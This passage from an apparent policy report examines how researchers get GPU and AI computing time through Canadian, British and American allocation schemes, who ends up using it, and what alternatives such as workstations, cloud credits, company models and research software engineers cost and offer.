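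The waiting times in the table also understate how long some people wait, because they start at the deadline. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*, applications for the 2026 round closed on 4 November 2025 and the awards began in early April. A researcher who had an idea the day after the deadline would have to apply in the next round, a year later, and would wait about 17 months in total. By then the model they planned to study could be out of date. They could start without an allocation, but only with work small enough to fit around other people's.

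Gateway avoids most of this delay because UKRI accepts applications at any time and aims to allocate hours every two weeks. But the hours expire after three months, and a group can't postpone its start once it has the award. If a group spends six weeks getting its software working on an unfamiliar machine, it has about seven weeks left and has to keep nine GPUs busy instead of five to use all its hours. An experienced group could manage that easily, but first-time users, whom the route is meant to attract, would benefit from preparing their code and data before applying.

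## Who gains from shared facilities, and the alternatives to them

A group that loses half of a three-month award to software problems will have little to report in its next application, and several schemes favour applicants with a record. Britain's open access call and Canada's competition both consider past GPU use. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada also lets eligible award holders renew with a short progress report, which staff check without a new scientific review. In the United States, the NAIRR Pilot told applicants in its 2024 *Frequently Asked Questions* that they should already have funding for the research itself.

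These rules reduce waste, but they may also give more computing time to researchers who already have plenty. Allen and Taufer describe a similar cycle in research funding. Universities with proposal staff, equipment and lighter teaching loads win more awards, which strengthen their position in the next round. They also report that the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, while the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A computing scheme that expects applicants to hold a grant would now exclude more people than before.

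### Whether small awards bring in new users

Facilities try to correct this with small awards that are easy to get. ACCESS, the NSF programme that replaced XSEDE in 2022, offers four sizes of award. Three require only a short application, and a board reviews requests for the largest twice a year. Graduate students can now lead projects, according to ACCESS (2026). The NAIRR pilot has startup projects for testing code, and Internet2 (2024) describes an NSF grant for enlisting campus computing staff to bring more people into the pilot. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* also called for special training and hands-on workshops for minority-serving institutions and universities outside the top research category.

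White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) found in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* that about 10% of ACCESS's roughly 11,500 direct users used about 90% of the computing time between September 2022 and December 2023. When they grouped usage by lead researcher instead, the top 10% accounted for a little under 80%.

This doesn't prove that the heavy users crowd anyone out, because a climate modeller may need millions of processor hours while a student testing a script may need ten. Campus clusters, which people can usually join without competing nationally for time, show a similar pattern. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that six of the University of Sydney's 657 active users each consumed over 1 million processor hours, and that one person at the University of New South Wales ran 19% of all jobs.

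A better test is whether easier rules attract new research groups, and the evidence is mixed. White and colleagues found that the number of lead researchers whose groups ran jobs stayed flat from 2014 to 2023. The number of users grew because groups added members, mainly graduate students. But ACCESS reports that it had twice as many projects and lead researchers as XSEDE by June 2026. Both could be true, since the ACCESS figure is more recent and may include people who took a small award and never ran a job. It would help to know how many first awards lead to a paper or a larger award.

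Websites called science gateways provide the best evidence that a shared machine can reach newcomers. They let scientists run a standard program on a supercomputer by filling in a form, without learning to use a scheduler. White and colleagues counted 35,185 gateway users, three times as many as used the machines directly, though some people used several gateways and some gateways didn't report their users. Gateway users used only 3% of the computing time, or about 3,500 core-hours each, which a 168-core node could supply in under a day. Half of the gateway users used I-TASSER, which predicts protein structures. ChemCompute, a chemistry gateway at Sonoma State University, had 1,873 users.

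Gateways are a cheap way to reach many people, but their users can run only what the developers have set up. A researcher who wants to train a new kind of model still needs an ordinary award of computing time.

In Britain, UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside 6 million GPU-hours over three years, initially split equally among 12 fellows. Each fellow's 500,000 hours would keep 19 GPUs running constantly for that period. Fellows first use a 10,000-hour Gateway award to learn the system, and officials can move unused hours to others in the group. The equal split removes the advantage of past users within the scheme, but only for 12 people who have already won a fellowship.

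### Which universities and disciplines receive time

In the United States, the universities with the most research activity, known as R1 universities, dominate the use of shared machines. The table gives figures from White and colleagues for 2014 to 2023.

| Type of university | Share of users | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (very high research activity) | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| R2 (high research activity) | 8.3% | 5.8% |
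| Master's universities with larger programmes | 5.3% | About 1% |

The average R1 user received about 1.6 times as much computing time as the average R2 user. This gap is modest, so most of the difference in total computing time between R1 and R2 universities comes from how many people use the machines. R1 universities also do most American academic research, so we would expect them to have a large share of it even under fair rules.

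The figures are a poor guide to AI because GPU jobs were a small, though fast-growing, fraction of the total. They also mostly cover the period before ACCESS simplified its applications.

Hart (2025), in *NAIRR pilot statistics and opportunities*, says the NAIRR pilot aims to widen access, particularly for people at institutions that might not otherwise have enough of it. The total of about 900 teams can't show whether the pilot has achieved this, because a team at Stanford counts the same as one at a small college. Judging the pilot, or Britain's AIRR, would require figures for the GPU-hours awarded to each type of university and each discipline.

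Data from Canada's national platform show use by discipline more clearly. The table uses counts of active users in March 2025 from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Annual Report 2024–25*.

| Discipline | Active users | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and life sciences | 4,909 | 20% |
| Computer and information science | 4,274 | 18% |
| Engineering | 4,131 | 17% |
| Medical science | 2,205 | 9% |
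| Physics | 1,977 | 8% |
| Chemistry and biochemistry | 1,856 | 8% |
| Environmental and earth science | 1,381 | 6% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1,178 | 5% |
| Astronomy | 683 | 3% |
| Social science | 500 | 2% |
| Psychology | 421 | 2% |
| Business | 248 | 1% |
| Humanities | 243 | 1% |

These shares would ideally be compared with each discipline's share of all Canadian researchers, but that would require a census with the same categories. Bianchini and colleagues' study offers a rough substitute. The precision of its estimates suggests that about five times as many scientists started using AI in medicine as in chemistry. The Canadian platform has only 1.2 medical users for each chemistry user. If Canada resembles the study's worldwide sample, then relative to the number of scientists in each field who take up AI, the platform has about four times as many chemists as medical researchers.

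That comparison is flawed because many of the chemists will be running simulations that have nothing to do with AI, and some medical researchers probably appear under biology. But it fits the evidence that chemists often calculate their own data on clusters and that many medical researchers can't move their data.

The table also counts people rather than computing time, and one chemist can use more of it than a hundred historians do. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada breaks down its 2025 competition results by machine, not discipline, but it links to a list of awarded projects that could give a better picture of each discipline's use. The competition received 702 applications in a year when the platform served 5,843 faculty members. At most 12% of faculty members therefore applied, and the winners received 70% of the GPU capacity.

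### How priority lists choose fields

The UK government's 2026 open access call named six priority areas: materials science, fusion energy, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Reviewers scored each proposal partly on how well it fitted these areas.

An ecologist who wants to identify birds in thousands of hours of recordings has no obvious place on this list. The best option would be AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and the use of AI to collect data. A linguist who studies how models learn grammar could apply under the same heading. Both might have to present their work as a study of methods, even if their questions are about birds or grammar. They could also apply for a Gateway award, whose 10,000 GPU-hours would cover most projects in either field.

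The government says it chose areas where Britain already excels and where AI could speed up discovery. This is a reasonable way to divide scarce computing hours, but it favours established strengths and doesn't reflect current use of AI. Linguistics had the highest rate of foundation-model use in Trišović and colleagues' count, but it isn't one of the chosen areas.

The American NAIRR Pilot's priorities have changed quickly. Its first call, in 2024, emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI (*NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*). *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) also listed health, farming, water and power systems, manufacturing, and the environment. By 2026, the pilot's list included combining simulations with AI, analysing sensitive data, and creating open-source models and datasets. The ecologist would have fitted the 2024 themes easily. The linguist would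 do better under the 2026 list by promising to release a dataset, and that list also suits chemists and medical researchers.

The pilot considers other AI projects "secondarily", so it may reject them when computing time is short. In May 2024 the NSF's director said that reviewers had approved 50 projects but the pilot lacked the resources to support them all, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

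Canada's reviewers don't work from a list of national priorities, though the research area can affect the size of a GPU award. The Dalhousie group that studies dairy cows and poultry received 558 CPU core-years as well as GPU time, and A2I2 reports that the whole award was worth about C$184,000. In the British call, the group would have had to present its work as AI for scientific discovery or engineering biology.

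A country could keep its priorities and still reserve some computing time for researchers working outside them. Setting aside 10% of the British call's 8 million GPU-hours would support 16 projects of the smallest size.

### Workstations, grants and cloud credits

Bianchini and colleagues suggest spreading workstations widely among researchers. Researchers can use a workstation without applying or queuing, and it can be installed in a hospital or laboratory whose data can't leave the site. It also suits the many projects that need only one or two GPUs. But most workstations sit idle at night and for much of the day, and each needs someone to maintain it. A hundred workstations in separate offices can't train one large model together, because they lack the fast links of a cluster.

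Cash grants let researchers decide for themselves what they need. A chemist can buy processors, a historian can pay people to check a model's answers, and a computer scientist can hire a programmer. The drawback is the staff time that applying takes. Allen and Taufer point out that universities recover some of the cost of running a successful grant but nothing for the time spent on failed proposals, and only 19% of proposals are funded. Researchers who buy separately also lose the discounts and high usage that come with a shared machine.

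Cloud credits suit short bursts of work, because a group can rent 64 GPUs for a week, use the newest chips and then stop paying. Over several years, though, renting usually costs more than owning, and researchers may also pay to store data and move it out. Canada piloted a single portal for commercial and community clouds, but only 15 researchers took part, too few to show whether a national scheme would work.

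### Access to company models

Paid or donated access to a company's model is the quickest way for a researcher without technical training to start, and it costs little for most text projects. But researchers can't inspect or preserve these models, and those who are formally granted access can't always use it.

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced models or computing. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about use or results. Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for universities but found only three across all ten. The bigger gap was between winning an award and getting permission to use it.

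Lavinda also followed one award of 25 seats at an American university whose policy required a review of even free AI tools. The request received an automatic ticket but no substantive answer in 18 days. This is a single case, and 18 days isn't long for a university, but an award with a fixed end date would have kept running during the wait. Large universities with existing contracts can probably approve such tools faster, so access may still differ between universities that receive equal awards.

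### Partnerships and research software staff

Universities can also share a machine through a regional or private partnership. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, will build a system called Garnet with a $334 million grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation (NCSA, 2026). The grant is more than nine times the NSF's award for the NAIRR Operations Center. Garnet should open in mid-2027 as part of a network that also includes Johns Hopkins University and the University of Chicago. The network will also provide expert support and software that should outlast the hardware.

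Partnerships like this can give a university access to hardware it could not afford, but the host often gains most. Illinois, for example, will reserve part of Garnet for its own researchers. Similarly, Allen and Taufer note that researchers in American states that win few research grants may find it easier to join large projects as partners than to lead them.

Research software engineers, who write and improve programs for scientists, help with a shortage of programming skill that hardware can't fix. SHARCNET, a computing consortium in Ontario, runs a competition in which researchers win programmers' time instead of machine time. In 2026, SHARCNET's *Programming Competition* warned applicants to expect only a limited number of awards because its programmers were already so busy. An engineer can help a chemist one month and a sociologist the next. But their salaries must be paid every year,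 and a group can lose vital knowledge when its only engineer leaves for a company.

### What $1 million buys

The following comparison covers three years and assumes round figures for 2026. A workstation with one high-end gaming card costs $10,000, an H100 rents for $2 an hour, and an engineer costs $160,000 a year including benefits. The national machine is priced at the Canadian platform's cost of about $1.20 per H100-hour.

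| Purchase | What $1 million buys over three years |
|---|---|
| Workstations | 100 machines with one gaming card each |
| Cloud computing | 500,000 H100-hours, or 19 GPUs running constantly |
| Time on a national machine, at cost | About 830,000 H100-hours, or 32 GPUs running constantly |
| Engineers | Two, with $40,000 left over |

If a gaming card is a quarter as fast as an H100, the workstations would match the cloud only if they ran 76% of the time, even ignoring the cost of electricity. At a more likely 10%, they would do the work of about 66,000 H100-hours. The cloud time, divided equally among 100 researchers, would give each 5,000 hours, enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model in the worked example. Workstations are therefore a poor way to buy computing power. Their advantage is that 100 people can experiment whenever they like without worrying about a budget.

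An engineer's value depends on how much computing they can improve. Doubling the speed of every job, roughly what Khandelwal and colleagues achieved with better settings, would halve the GPU-hours used. The savings would cover the engineer's salary if the researchers' jobs would otherwise take at least 160,000 GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 18 rented H100s running constantly. A department with four GPUs couldn't justify the post on those savings alone, but it might need the engineer to get its projects working at all.

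### Dependence on a few companies

Several of these alternatives could make public research dependent on a few companies. AI developers run six of the ten programmes that Lavinda examined, and two of the others give credits for Anthropic's models or Google's cloud. The NAIRR pilot also offers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). A company that gives credits decides whom to help and when to stop, and it gains users who have built their methods around its product.

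One reply is that many researchers would otherwise have no access, and that scientists already buy microscopes and sequencing machines from a few manufacturers without giving up their independence. The comparison works better for chips than for credits, because a university that owns a chip can keep using it whatever the manufacturer thinks of its research, but can use credits only as long as the company honours them.

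Researchers still depend somewhat on chip manufacturers, because software written for one manufacturer's chips may need a lot of work before it runs on another's. Public funders can reduce this dependence by buying from several manufacturers. Britain chose AMD chips for Zenith, and the NAIRR pilot offers specialised processors from companies such as Cerebras and Groq. Garnet will start with NVIDIA's chips.

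Credits need different safeguards. Programmes could state an end date and guarantee the right to publish unfavourable results. Researchers could repeat part of each study on an open model. A public body could also buy credits and distribute them, so that a company wouldn't decide who can test its products. Researchers who study a closed model will always depend on its developer to some extent.

### Matching the remedy to the field

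In medicine, new GPUs would often be most useful inside the secure environments that hold patient data. The NAIRR pilot has a branch for this kind of work, NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy (University of Arizona HPC, 2025). General cloud credits would help mainly with public data.

Chemists and materials scientists need ordinary processors for quantum calculations, and GPUs with fast double-precision arithmetic if their software can use them. The need for ordinary processors is easier to meet, as Canada's results show. Double-precision speed varies even among GPUs of the same generation. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which Garnet will use, includes both the B200, which is fast in double precision, and the B300, which isn't. A centre that bought B300s for AI would therefore do little for many chemists.

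Biologists who use standard tools may gain most from gateways, because they can run a prediction without owning a cluster or learning to operate one. Weather scientists and computer scientists who want to train large models several times need large awards of computing time on a shared machine, which workstations cannot replace.

Social scientists and humanities researchers mostly need access to models and someone to help them. If 200 researchers at a university each sorted 100,000 articles with a strong commercial model, at $800 per researcher, the total would be $160,000, the same as an engineer costs for a year. With a small commercial model, at $16 per researcher, the total would be $3,200. If the small model was accurate enough, the university could pay for it and hire the engineer for about the same money. The engineer could also set up an open model on the university's own GPUs for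 interviews and other private material.
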